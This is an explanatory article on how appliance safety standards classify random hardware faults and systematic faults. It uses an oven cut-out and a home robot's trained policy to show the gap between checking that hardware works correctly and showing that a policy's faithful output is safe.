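# Random and systematic faults in appliance software standards, and the dangerous output of a trained policy

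## Appliance controls, faults and trained policies

Ovens, washing machines, boilers and many other household appliances contain a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip that reads sensors and switches motors and heaters on and off. Safety standards for these appliances specify how the electronics must respond when a component fails, and how manufacturers must develop the software to limit mistakes. Both sets of rules suit machines whose engineers specified every step. In many newer home robots, however, a neural network controls the arm, and the arm can injure someone even when the computer runs exactly as its makers built it.

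Intertek's *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), a short guide from a testing company, describes how appliances used to rely on bimetal thermostats and mechanical relays for safety. Laboratories qualified these parts by running them through endurance tests and measuring how far they drifted. A bimetal strip is simple: it bends as it warms until it breaks a contact. Firmware, the software stored in the chip, now does much of this work, and switching a relay ten thousand times reveals very little about whether the code controlling it is correct.

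### An oven whose software has two jobs

In an electric oven that cooks at up to 250 °C, a sensor produces a voltage, and a converter in the microcontroller turns the voltage into a number. The program acts as a thermostat, comparing that number with the temperature the cook has chosen. It closes a relay to connect the heater to the mains when the oven is too cool, and opens the relay when the oven is too hot. This loop repeats several times a second while the oven is on.

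If the relay's contacts weld together, the heater stays on even after the program switches its output off. To guard against this, the oven has a second sensor and a second relay in series with the first. Another part of the program opens the second relay whenever the second sensor reads more than 280 °C. The cook cannot change this limit and normally never encounters it.

The thermostat code is functional because it makes the oven do its work, while the 280 °C code is protective because it is meant to prevent a hazard. The main appliance standard, IEC 60335-1, distinguishes the two by whether a part acts during normal or abnormal operation. *Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an identical Indian edition of the standard, defines a thermostat as a device that keeps a temperature between limits during normal operation. A thermal cut-out limits the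 temperature during abnormal operation, and the user cannot alter its setting. More generally, a protective electronic circuit prevents a hazardous situation under abnormal operating conditions.

If a manufacturer relies on a programmable protective circuit to comply with the standard, clause 22.46 requires the circuit's software to contain measures against a listed set of faults. The clause exempts software that serves a functional purpose or merely keeps the appliance within its limits for normal heating. So the requirement applies to the 280 °C code but not to the thermostat code, although both run on the same chip and switch the same heater.

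This can seem backwards, since a broken thermostat is what makes the oven dangerous, but a durability rule elsewhere in the standard suggests the reasoning. Manufacturers must declare that a thermostat will last at least 10,000 cycles, while 300 are enough for a cut-out that resets itself. The standard waives the minimum for a control that operates during the normal heating test, provided the appliance still meets the requirements with that control short-circuited. If the oven is still safe with the part out of action, it wasn't relying on that part for protection. The same test works only roughly for software, because the standard allows parts of a protective circuit to do functional work as well, and the two jobs are then harder to separate.

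### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. Many of them use the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, including stored data, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error, so somebody has to decide what counts as the cause.

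The oven's memory stores the temperature limit of 280 °C in binary, as 0000 0001 0001 1000. A defective memory cell flips the digit worth 512 from 0 to 1, which raises the stored limit to 280 + 512, or 792 °C.

The defective cell is the fault, and the value 792 is the error. No failure has occurred yet, and one may never occur. While the thermostat holds the oven at 200 °C, the protective code compares 200 with 792 and leaves the second relay closed, as it would with the correct value. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent until something detects it, and note that many errors never show outside the system, because the system overwrites them or never uses the part of its state that contains them.

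A month later the contacts of the first relay weld shut. The oven passes 250 °C, then 280 °C, and the second relay stays closed. The protective function has now failed, and its failure is in turn a fault in the larger system, the oven, which keeps heating until it chars the cabinet next to it. A routine that rereads the memory every few minutes would have had a month to find the 792 and shut the oven down.

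A mistake in the specification can cause the same kitchen fire even when all the hardware works. Suppose the engineer who wrote the specification misjudged how much heat the cabinet could take and set the limit at 380 °C, and the programmers implemented that limit correctly. This still counts as a failure under the definition from Avižienis and colleagues, which covers both a service that does not comply with its specification and one whose specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Engineers call the bad memory cell a random hardware fault because nobody can predict when it will break. They call the misjudged limit a systematic fault because the developers built it into every oven of that model. Rereading the memory would not reveal the systematic fault, since the memory correctly holds the value the designers chose.

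### The two standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes both standards that matter here. IEC 60335-1, written by technical committee TC 61, covers the appliance as a whole. According to IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), the catalogue entry for the current sixth edition, the standard applies to household appliances of up to 250 volts on a single-phase supply and 480 volts otherwise, including battery-operated ones. It is Part 1, the general requirements, and a separate Part 2 for each type of appliance adds to or modifies them. More than 135 standards refer to Part 1, according to *50 Years of CENELEC/TC 61 Keeping Household Appliances Safe* (2026) from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations.

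IEC 60730-1 covers the automatic control inside the appliance, which may be a thermostat, a timer or an electronic board with a microcontroller. Another committee, TC 72, is responsible for it, and IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022) lists its sixth edition, which deals with the functional safety of controls as well as their inherent safety. Functional safety means, roughly, that a safety function works when needed. The appliance standard, IEC 60335-1, names IEC 60730-1 as the relevant standard for automatic controls, and a table in IEC 60730-1 lists the faults that protective software must handle. An amendment to the appliance standard, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), updated the reference to the 2022 edition.

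IEC 60730-1 also sorts control functions into three classes by their role in safety. The definitions here come from *Background Information*, documentation by the chip maker Microchip, and the everyday examples come from Renesas, another chip maker. Class A functions, such as a room thermostat or a timer, are not relied on for the safety of the equipment. Class B functions, such as a thermal cut-off or a washing machine's door lock, prevent unsafe operation. Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions.

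The oven's 280 °C code would be class B. The current edition of IEC 60335-1 uses two lists of faults, one more demanding than the other, and does not itself sort software into class B and class C. IEC 60730-1 still has the classes, and engineers still refer to them. A draft amendment that TC 72 circulated in January 2026, whose European form is CENELEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), would add a "class Ae".

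### What a trained policy is

In robotics a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers can write one by hand. A trained policy is a neural network, and in symbols it looks like this:

a = π_θ(o)

Here o is the observation, which consists of the current camera images, the angles of the joints, and perhaps an instruction such as "bring the kettle to the table". The output a is a command to the motors, and θ is the list of weights, which can contain millions or billions of numbers. The computer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum (setting negative results to zero, for instance) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with other weights. The last layer outputs a. The motors require new commands many times a second, so the robot runs the network repeatedly as new images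 arrive.

A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It usually starts with random numbers, or with a network that already does a related task, and adjusts the weights in small steps. In one common method, people demonstrate a task by steering the robot through it while the robot records what it sensed and what they made it do, producing many pairs of an observation o_i and an action a_i. The program then adjusts the weights to make the average of ‖π_θ(o_i) − a_i‖² small, so that the network's commands come close to the demonstrators'. In the other main method, trial and error, the robot or a simulation of it attempts the task many times, a formula scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well.

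Either way, the developers influence behaviour through the examples or the score. If no recording shows a child next to a hot kettle, no term in that average concerns children and kettles. The network will still produce a command when the situation arises, because it produces one for every input. That command may be sensible, since networks often generalise to situations absent from their training data, but it may also be terrible, and the training average does not determine which.

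If someone asks why the oven's heater switched off, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares the temperature with 280 and opens the relay. An engineer can also read all of the robot's ordinary code, which loads the weights, does the multiplications and sends the results to the motor drives. But this code could be identical in a robot that slows down near children and in one that does not. Only the weights would differ, and one cannot expect to find a single weight, or a distinct group of them, that means "slow down near children".

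### A kettle and a child

A home robot might pick up a kettle holding a litre of boiling water and carry it towards the table as a small child runs across the kitchen. Given the camera image at that moment, the policy might output a quick swing of the arm, at 1.5 metres a second, that moves the kettle past the child's face, missing it by a few centimetres. At fifty commands a second, the kettle would travel three centimetres between commands.

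Nothing in the robot has broken. Its memory holds the weights that the manufacturer installed, the clock keeps time, the processor multiplies correctly and the motors follow their commands. If an engineer fed the same image and joint angles to a new robot of the same model, it would make the same swing, unless the policy uses random numbers on purpose. The command that produced the swing is a faithful output, meaning one that the program and its stored weights prescribe for the given input, computed without a hardware fault.

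The appliance standard would probably apply to this robot, though a manufacturer could dispute that. The introduction to IEC 60335-1 invites countries to consider applying the standard, as far as is reasonable, to appliances that no Part 2 mentions and to appliances "designed on new principles", taking into account risks such as hazardous moving parts. The standard's scope generally excludes children playing with an appliance, but this child is only running past.

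The robot's software is harder to classify because the policy that carries the kettle looks functional but may also protect people. Clause 22.46 exempts functional software from the fault measures. The short-circuit test here is whether the robot would still be safe if the policy were replaced with one that takes no account of people. If something else would slow or stop the arm, that provides the protection and the policy is functional. Otherwise, the manufacturer has been relying on the policy to keep boiling water away from the child, so the policy is protective even if the documentation calls it functional.

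The vocabulary of faults fits awkwardly too. IEC 60335-1 defines a dangerous malfunction as "unintended operation of the appliance that may impair safety". Nobody intended the swing, yet the robot operated as built. The oven's charred cabinet could be traced back to a stored 792 that should have been 280. In the kettle case, every number in memory is the one the manufacturer put there, and no document ever specified the arm's path. If the swing is a failure, what kind of fault caused it? And which check, inside the computer or outside it, could detect the danger before the water reaches the child?

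## Random hardware faults and how a control finds them

The oven's defective memory cell is a random hardware fault, the kind that self-tests in an appliance control are meant to find. The terms for these faults and tests come from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics in any industry. IEC treats it as a basic safety publication, which product committees draw on when they write their own standards. A draft third edition of its definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists both appliance committees, TC 61 and TC 72, as interested committees on its cover sheet.

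### Random times and predictable rates

*Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the 2010 edition's definition of a random hardware failure. Such a failure occurs "at a random time" and results from one or more "degradation mechanisms in the hardware". For example, electric current slowly pushes metal atoms along a chip's thinnest wires until one breaks. Repeated heating and cooling cracks solder joints, and thin insulating layers eventually break down. Strictly, the broken wire is the fault, and the definition describes the resulting failure.

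The processes that degrade hardware run at different speeds, and components vary slightly in manufacture, so two boards of the same design may fail years apart. A note to the definition of random hardware failure concludes that equipment with many components fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". Ladkin warned that "random" in IEC 61508 means "that your kit breaks", which is not how statisticians use the word.

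Engineers usually write the failure rate as λ and assume it stays constant over a part's useful life. The probability that a part still works after t hours is then e^(−λt), and a ten-year-old chip that still works is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Failures that arrive this way form a Poisson process. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* equates the constant rate of this process with the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, which IEC 61508 limits.

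A constant failure rate is a tolerable assumption, even though the word "degradation" suggests that parts fail more often as they age. It works because a board contains many parts that wear in different ways, and manufacturers try to screen out early failures and retire equipment before wear becomes the main cause of failure.

Random hardware failure rates are so small that engineers count them in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure in a billion hours. A protective circuit with 100 FIT of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would stop it from protecting anyone, has a dangerous failure rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The mean time to such a failure is ten million hours, or about 1,140 years.

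No oven runs that long, but a manufacturer may have a million of them in use. If they stay plugged in all year, the manufacturer can expect 1,000,000 × 8,760 × 10⁻⁷ = 876 dangerous failures, though nobody could predict which ovens will fail. A Poisson process with that average has a standard deviation of about 30 (the square root of 876), so in most years the number would fall between about 820 and 935.

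Self-tests reduce the number that matters. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the tests detect. If the tests cover 90%, the undetected rate is

(1 − 0.90) × 100 FIT = 10 FIT

and in the million ovens the tests would find about 788 of the year's 876 failures and miss 88. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four integrity levels, partly by their rate of dangerous failure. For functions in frequent or continuous use, level 2 covers rates from 100 up to 1,000 FIT, and level 3 covers rates from 10 up to 100. By this arithmetic alone, 90% coverage lifts the circuit from level 2 to level 3, as long as the oven reaches a safe state promptly whenever a test fails. (Appliance standards use their own classes A, B and C, and neither scheme relies on the arithmetic alone.) Since these sums cover only hardware, an engineer who set the cut-out at 380 °C by mistake would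 have added nothing to the 100 FIT or to the 10.

### A stuck register, a flipped bit and a slow clock

A register is a small store inside a processor that holds numbers the processor is working on. If a short circuit ties one cell of an eight-bit register to ground, that cell reads 0 whatever the program writes there. An oven with this fault may work normally for weeks, because many numbers have a 0 in that position.

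To find the fault, the control writes a known pattern such as 0101 0101 into the register and reads it back. If the cell worth 4 is stuck at 0, the control reads 0101 0001 and the test fails. The control then writes the opposite pattern, 1010 1010, which would expose the same cell if it were stuck at 1. The reference here is the pattern itself, which the programmer put into the test.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), an Indian edition of the part of IEC 61508 that describes testing techniques, includes this pair of patterns. It also describes a variant that moves a single digit step by step through the register, and gives it a diagnostic coverage of only 90%. Testing is difficult partly because the processor that may be faulty has to run the test on itself.

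The program and its constants, such as the 280 °C limit, are stored in memory that should never change after the oven leaves the factory. Flash memory holds each bit as a small trapped charge, which can leak away over the years until the bit is misread. Writing test patterns over this memory would destroy the program, so manufacturers use a checksum.

Before the oven ships, the manufacturer's tools treat the whole block of memory as one long binary number, divide it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and store the remainder. The oven periodically repeats the division and compares the new remainder with the stored one. A single flipped bit always changes the remainder, so this test would detect a limit that had changed from 280 to 792.

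Larger corruption can go undetected by chance. A 16-bit remainder has 65,536 possible values, and if a fault scrambles the memory at random, the new remainder is about equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it matches the stored value is 1 in 65,536, or about 0.0015%. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition accordingly gives the coverage as about 99.998%. For an 8-bit remainder, the chance is 1 in 256 and the coverage is 99.6%, the figure Renesas also lists as the class C requirement for a chip's permanent memory. In both cases, the stored value is computed from the memory's contents at the factory.

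A drifting clock is harder to detect from inside the processor, which takes each step when an oscillator ticks and measures time by counting the ticks. Cheap oscillators speed up or slow down with temperature and age, and a quartz crystal can crack if someone drops the board. If the clock runs 5% slow, a ten-minute limit on heating lasts about ten and a half minutes, but the program still counts ten minutes.

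The control therefore needs a second clock. An oven can use the mains, which in Europe completes a cycle every 20 milliseconds. An 8 MHz processor clock should tick 160,000 times in that interval, and one that is 5% slow ticks only 152,000 times. Some Renesas chips have a built-in circuit for measuring clock frequency. Comparing the clocks does not show which one has drifted, but the control can shut the oven down either way. The comparison misses drift only if both clocks drift by the same proportion, which is unlikely.

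### Bits flipped by radiation

All of these faults involve a part that has worn, leaked or broken. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a reply to Ladkin, Morgan (2018) raised a case that seems to fall outside the definition. If "a few stray photons zap a bit in memory", the event is random in the physicist's sense, but hardly anyone would call it degradation.

Neutrons and alpha particles, rather than photons, usually cause soft errors, in which a memory cell's stored value changes but the hardware is undamaged. *random hardware faults* (2014), an article on embedded computing, explains how this happens in static memory, where each cell consists of two small circuits that hold each other at a 0 or a 1. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons, and when one of these hits an atom in the cell, it causes a pulse of current that can override the stored value. The cell then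 holds the wrong digit until the next write corrects it.

Soft errors are common enough to matter, and their frequency fits the definition. The same article reports that computers at high altitude in Boulder, Colorado, had 3.5 to 4.8 times as many errors from cosmic rays as computers near sea level in Vermont. In a survey it describes, 69% of 193 corporate servers had at least one random error in sixteen months, although that count included intermittent errors from poor or worn hardware. According to *soft errors hard facts*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, alpha particles from the chip's own packaging cause about as many flips at ground level as neutrons do.

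Read literally, the definition supports Morgan. Yet IEC 61508 has only two categories, so a failure outside this one would have to be systematic, and a neutron strike fits even worse there because repeating the same inputs does not reproduce it. The standards treat soft errors as random hardware faults despite the word "degradation" in the definition. According to Analog Devices, engineers largely ignored soft errors in reliability predictions until the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentioned them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft revision of ISO 13849-2 for industrial machines, adds an annex on soft errors and classes them as random hardware faults that engineers can quantify from measured data. In practice, then, a fault belongs in this category if it occurs at an unpredictable time and at a measurable rate, whether or not it damages the silicon.

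A memory pattern test checks whether a cell can still hold both a 0 and a 1, so a cell that a neutron has flipped passes. If the test saves the cell's contents and restores them afterwards, it restores the wrong value. The ISO draft therefore lists memory pattern tests and offline processor self-tests as ineffective against soft errors like this.

A control can detect flipped bits in memory by storing extra information with the data. The simplest form is a parity bit, which the hardware sets so that each word of memory contains, for example, an even number of 1s. If the count is odd when the processor reads the word back, a bit has flipped. Two flips in one word cancel out and go undetected. Error-correcting code (ECC) adds several bits per word, and Analog Devices notes that it can typically detect two flips and repair one. The hardware recalculates the extra bits each time the program writes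 a number, so the method also works for memory whose contents keep changing.

The ISO draft gives the example of a machine controller with two gigabytes of working memory, of which only about one megabyte holds safety-related software. The chip's maker specifies 100 FIT of soft errors per megabyte. The draft assumes that half of these errors would be dangerous and calculates a rate of 50 FIT, or one dangerous error in 2,283 years.

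The same arithmetic gives a much higher fault rate for a robot policy. A network with seven billion weights, stored in one byte each, occupies about seven gigabytes, and the robot uses all of them to compute its movements. At 100 FIT per megabyte, that is 700,000 FIT, or one flipped bit for every 1,430 hours of running. A robot that ran continuously without error correction would therefore get a wrong weight about every two months. Real rates vary a good deal between types of memory, but a household robot could plausibly have a few such flips in its lifetime.

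### What flipped bits do to neural networks

A flipped bit in the oven's temperature limit could start a kitchen fire, while a flipped bit in one of a network's seven billion weights may have no noticeable effect. Researchers measure the effect by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a number while the network runs and compare the result with that of a clean run. They cannot test every bit, so they test a sample. Many studies assume that faults flip single bits independently of one another, as *TreeFI* (2026) does in its method for reducing the number of samples.

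Earlier studies mostly concerned networks that classify images. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) describes one that found that single flips in the most significant bits of the weights could reduce a network's answers to near-random guesses. The effect of a flip depends largely on how the computer stores the weight. In floating-point formats, some bits encode an exponent, so one flip can turn a weight of 0.01 into a number with more than thirty digits. In the eight-bit integer format INT8, a weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplied by a fixed scale, so one flip can change the stored number by at most 128.

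*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested large trained policies that follow written instructions and might run a home robot. The study was about sabotage, but it included random bit flips as a control, and these are closer to what radiation does. Flipping 300 random bits in one model's INT8 weights changed its commands by only about 0.004, compared with a typical command size of 0.8. In a 16-bit floating-point format, ten or more random flips were enough to make the network produce invalid numbers instead of commands.

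They then tested another version of the model on simulated tasks. It succeeded in 88% of fifty trials with intact weights and in 80% with 300 random flips. Gao and colleagues call the random flips harmless, which slightly overstates the result, because fifty trials are too few to distinguish a real loss of eight percentage points from bad luck. Still, at the rate of one flip per 1,430 hours, a robot would have to run continuously for about 49 years to accumulate 300. The researchers also emulated 100 random flips in the weights of a different model running on a real arm. The arm succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with the flips and 14 of 20 without them.

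A few bits are much more sensitive than the average suggests. When Gao and colleagues chose the bits deliberately, one to five flips reduced the success rate in simulation to zero in that same model. With 100 chosen flips, again emulated, the real arm failed all 20 attempts. The damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers. Neutrons hit bits at random, so the random results are the better guide to hardware faults, but they do not rule out a rare single flip with a large effect.

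A fault can also corrupt the calculation without changing the weights. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that appear when designers lower a chip's voltage to save battery power and some signals arrive too late as a result. The main test subject was an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model with nearly eight billion weights plans the task in steps, and a much smaller network, the controller, picks each movement. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of the multiplications and ran each trial at least a hundred times.

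The planner's success rate collapsed when about 2 bits in 100 million were wrong. The controller's did not collapse until about 1 bit in 10,000 was wrong, a rate 5,000 times higher. Xie and colleagues attribute part of this gap to how often each network runs. The controller produces a new movement at every step, so its next output can make up for a bad one, whereas a single misleading plan can send the agent in the wrong direction for hundreds of steps. The planner also contains a few unusually large internal values, and one corrupted number can badly distort the averages that later layers depend on.

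The effect also depended on what the agent was doing. Errors only changed its path while it searched for trees, but similar errors could make the task fail while it was chopping one, because chopping requires a precise sequence of strokes. A robot would probably also tolerate a stray command better while crossing an empty room than while pouring from a kettle.

Xie and colleagues recovered most of the performance lost to these errors with a simple check. They recorded the range of values that the multiplications produce in normal operation and added a circuit that sets anything outside that range to zero. With 1 bit in 100,000 wrong, the planner failed every trial of two basic tasks without the check, but succeeded in 85% of trials on one and 83% on the other with it. The circuit cannot restore the right number, but a zero disrupts the network much less than a huge wrong value does.

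Real faults are more varied than the ones in these experiments. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to simulate faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor, the type of chip that often runs large networks. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns. Some faults changed several bits at once, and others produced zeros, infinities or invalid numbers.

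*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes an experiment that exposed a chip running a small handwritten-digit recognition network to a neutron beam. The network's accuracy stayed near 82% in runs of about twenty minutes. In two of six runs lasting around four hours, it dropped suddenly and by a large amount, possibly because of faults outside the memory cells that simulations usually corrupt. A digit recogniser is very different from a robot policy, and the beam was far more intense than natural radiation, but such abrupt failures would not show up in an experiment that only flips bits in the weights.

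These experiments also measure reliability more than danger. A trial counts as a success if the robot puts the bowl on the plate, even if the arm took a path that would have hit a bystander, and as a failure if the robot stops short and does nothing. A manufacturer therefore can't use the success rate, whether it is 80% or 0%, to determine how often a flipped bit would make a robot swing a kettle at someone.

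### What self-tests do for a robot

A robot like the one with the kettle would probably have small microcontrollers at its joints, as well as the larger computer that runs the policy. The appliance tests apply to the microcontrollers almost unchanged. A stuck bit in a joint controller could cause a violent movement when the policy had commanded a gentle one, and a pattern test has a good chance of finding the stuck bit. A clock test matters too, because the policy learned to act at a certain pace. If it issues fifty commands a second and the clock runs 5% slow, each command lasts 21 milliseconds instead of 20.

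The weights are constants, like the oven's 280, so the manufacturer can store a checksum for them, but checking it takes longer because the network is large. A computer that can read ten gigabytes a second would need 0.7 seconds to read seven gigabytes, and the robot would have sent 35 commands in that time. ECC memory suits the weights better because it checks every word as the processor reads it and repairs single-bit flips. The checksum can then serve as a second check and confirm that the right file was loaded.

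Neither method covers the arithmetic. *FATCAT* (2026), whose experiments include a policy driving a real robot arm, shows that a brief disturbance can change a network's output while leaving the stored weights intact. The robot can detect such an error by computing each command twice and comparing the results. This at least doubles the computation, and if the policy uses random numbers, both runs must use the same ones. Range checks like the one in *CREATE* need much less computation but miss wrong values within the normal range.

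Together these tests give engineers good reason to believe that the command reaching the motors is the one the policy computed. This is useful both while the robot is running and after an accident. If the log shows that every test passed up to the moment of the swing, investigators can treat a hardware fault as unlikely and start with the weights, the training data and the decisions behind them.

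When a test fails, the control must respond safely, which is easier to arrange in an oven than in a robot. The oven opens a relay and cools down. A robot arm can have brakes that clamp when the power goes off, as the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes for motors. But the ISO draft warns against relying on a loss of power where this would itself create a hazard, as when a machine loses its clamping force and drops a workpiece. A robot that detects a flipped bit while holding a litre of boiling water in a kettle therefore has to stop the arm without releasing the gripper.

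## Systematic faults and the dispute over the dividing line

The oven cut-out that its designers mistakenly set at 380 °C has a systematic fault, and IEC 61508 calls the resulting failure a systematic failure. The standard defines this as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or another relevant factor. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, has the same wording.

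"Deterministic" here means that the same conditions produce the same failure every time. According to one of the notes to the definition, which Ladkin quoted in full, an engineer can bring about a systematic failure by simulating its cause. If the cut-out is set at 380 °C, heating any oven of that model to 350 °C will show the problem.

The other half of the definition concerns how to eliminate a systematic failure. According to another note, a repair that modifies nothing usually leaves the cause in place. If a technician replaces the oven's control board with a new one of the same model, the new board will have the same limit of 380 °C. Morgan, who raised the objection about memory bits, also asked how anyone could eliminate a systematic failure by documenting it. Changing a document can eliminate the failure if an error in the document caused it. If a manual tells installers to leave 5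 millimetres of air behind an oven that needs 50, cabinets will overheat until someone corrects the manual.

### A wrong sign in the oven's program

Suppose a later model of the oven has two protective sensors, one at the front and one at the back. The program should take the higher reading and open the second relay if that reading exceeds 280 °C. The programmer types "<" where ">" belongs, so the program takes the lower reading.

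As long as heat spreads evenly, the two readings nearly agree and the mistake makes no difference. The oven passes a test in which an engineer disables the thermostat and waits for the relay to open. Then a cook puts in a large tray that blocks the fan. The thermostat's sensor is near the front, which stays too cool, so the heater keeps running. The back reaches 300 °C while the front is at 230. The program compares 230 with 280 and leaves the relay closed.

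Every oven of that model will do this whenever its sensors read 300 and 230, even if its chip is working perfectly. The self-tests don't detect the fault. Even the checksum matches, because the manufacturer calculated it from a program that already contained the wrong sign. To remove the fault, a programmer has to change one character, and the manufacturer has to get the new version into the ovens.

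### Why software gets a grade and no failure rate

All software failures are systematic under IEC 61508, as Ladkin's *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out, because software doesn't wear out. When a worn memory cell corrupts a program, the fault is in the cell. It is harder to say whether a trained policy's dangerous output is also a systematic failure, since nobody wrote the policy's weights.

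The standard gives no failure rate for systematic faults, on the grounds that nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. An engineer can look up how often similar capacitors have failed, but a count of sign errors in other companies' programs reveals little about whether this program has one. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020), another message to the safety engineers' mailing list, describes the omission as deliberate. The standard uses a grade called systematic capability instead of a probability.

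The scale runs from SC 1 to SC 4, to match the four safety integrity levels. A grade expresses confidence that, with respect to systematic faults, a component is good enough for a safety function at the corresponding level. The grade holds only if people use the component according to its safety manual. In the talk *Systematic Capability for Elements*, functional safety consultant Reeve (2014) showed a specimen data sheet for a position sensor. The sheet lists 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour (2,100 FIT) under random hardware failures, but only "SC 2" for systematic faults.

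A manufacturer can earn the grade by following the standard's development process, which includes tables of recommended techniques. One is black-box testing, in which testers try inputs without looking at how the system works inside. The recommended effectiveness of this testing is low at levels 1 and 2, medium at level 3 and high at level 4. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that a component is proven in use or, for existing software, meet a separate set of conditions.

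Ladkin thought the general idea "sort of right". A program written in SPARK, a language designed to support mathematical proof, and translated by well-checked tools deserves more trust than one from an unsupervised contractor. But he objected to the "check-boxy" way the standard awards the grade, based on whether developers used formal methods, regardless of how, why or for what.

This grade doesn't combine across components the way a failure rate does. According to Reeve, two redundant SC 2 components can together reach SC 3 if they are independent enough, but a third SC 2 component adds nothing. The combination can be at most one step above its weakest member. Duplicating a chip helps against wear because two chips rarely fail in the same hour. Duplicating the program with the wrong sign doesn't help, because both copies fail on the same tray at the same moment.

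The third edition of IEC 61508 keeps the grade. According to IEC (2026), it clarifies the difference between the capability a component has achieved and the integrity level an application requires. IEC members' voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026.

### Can a deterministic fault have a failure rate?

Some engineers reject probabilities for software altogether. They argue that a program either contains a fault or doesn't, and that if it does, it fails every time it receives the relevant input. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, someone who helped write a proposed annex on software statistics complained that hearing this argument again was like going back forty years.

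Ladkin's *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* accepts that a program which fails on an input will always fail on it. But the process that supplies the inputs may be random, and then the failures arrive at random too. Suppose cooks block the fan badly enough to trigger the fault in one session out of 100,000, and each oven runs 200 sessions a year:

200 × 1/100,000 = 0.002 failures a year ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour

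That is about 230 FIT, more than twice the 100 FIT assumed earlier for dangerous hardware failures in the protective circuit. At that rate, a million ovens would have about 2,000 such failures a year. So it seems that a deterministic fault can, in principle, have a failure rate.

The rate may not be reliable, because it depends on the cooks as well as the oven. If a recipe that needs a large tray becomes popular, the rate could rise tenfold without any change to the ovens. The proposed annex's co-author conceded a similar point. The statistical models assume either that uses of a program are independent trials with a fixed chance of failure, or that failures arrive at a constant rate. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* calls such models plausible for many systems and clearly inapplicable to some, and leaves users to show that their own system meets the conditions.

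There is also a practical difficulty. The manufacturer can calculate 230 FIT only after discovering the fault, and by then it should be correcting the sign. What it needs beforehand is a limit on the rate of faults nobody has found, which it can get only from a long period without failures. By the same survival formula as for hardware, 95% confidence that the rate λ is below 100 FIT requires

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/λ = 30 million hours

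without a single dangerous failure. That means running about 3,400 ovens day and night for a year, under the conditions they will meet in kitchens. Ladkin's analysis treats changed software as a new item, so strictly speaking every update restarts the count. The committee's refusal to put a rate on software looks more reasonable in this light, even if the argument from determinism is wrong.

IEC 61508 allows some evidence from experience, since a component can qualify for its grade through use. IEC's list of changes in the third edition includes new wording, explanations and examples for the annex on this route.

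The same dispute arises over hardware. In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025), a journal paper on hardware alone, Schäbe argues that systematic failures are deterministic only in the sense that each has one definite cause, which the environment triggers at a random time. For instance, a board that cannot withstand a low temperature allowed by its specification fails on the first day that is cold enough. Similarly, a mechanical part that was designed too thin is subject to a form of fatigue that a thicker part would have avoided. Failure rates may still make sense in both cases, although the design mistake has changed them.

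Schäbe also describes cases where failure probabilities no longer apply. Railway electronics that aren't properly separated from the high voltage that drives the train will fail as soon as that voltage reaches them, whatever failure rates were measured in a laboratory. Another example is an attacker who chooses the moment and the input. Someone who knew about the oven's wrong sign could trigger the fault deliberately instead of waiting for the one session in 100,000 where it occurs by chance.

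A laboratory test that never included high voltage provides no information about how often contact with high voltage happens, even though an engineer could count such contacts. Measures against systematic faults therefore help to keep the figures for random faults valid, because they rule out conditions that the figures don't cover. Schäbe adds that experts compiled these measures from experience and that there is no proof they are sufficient.

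### Which failures to count

People who keep records of failures disagree about which ones to count. exida, a company that collects failure data on industrial safety equipment, recommends counting all of them. According to its *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee left out systematic failures because it assumed that a correction would always prevent the failure from recurring. In practice corrections sometimes fail, and a safety device that doesn't respond is equally useless whatever the reason. If a correction does work, later data will show fewer failures.

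Thomas, a safety engineer, makes a similar case in *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, an essay on the related standard for process plants. Certified failure rates are often ten times lower than the rates that plants experience. Thomas blames certificates that exclude corrosion, vibration, freezing and operator error as "systematic". Thomas also points to an inconsistency in the standard, which requires calculations to include failures that disable several redundant parts at once, even though most of those have systematic causes.

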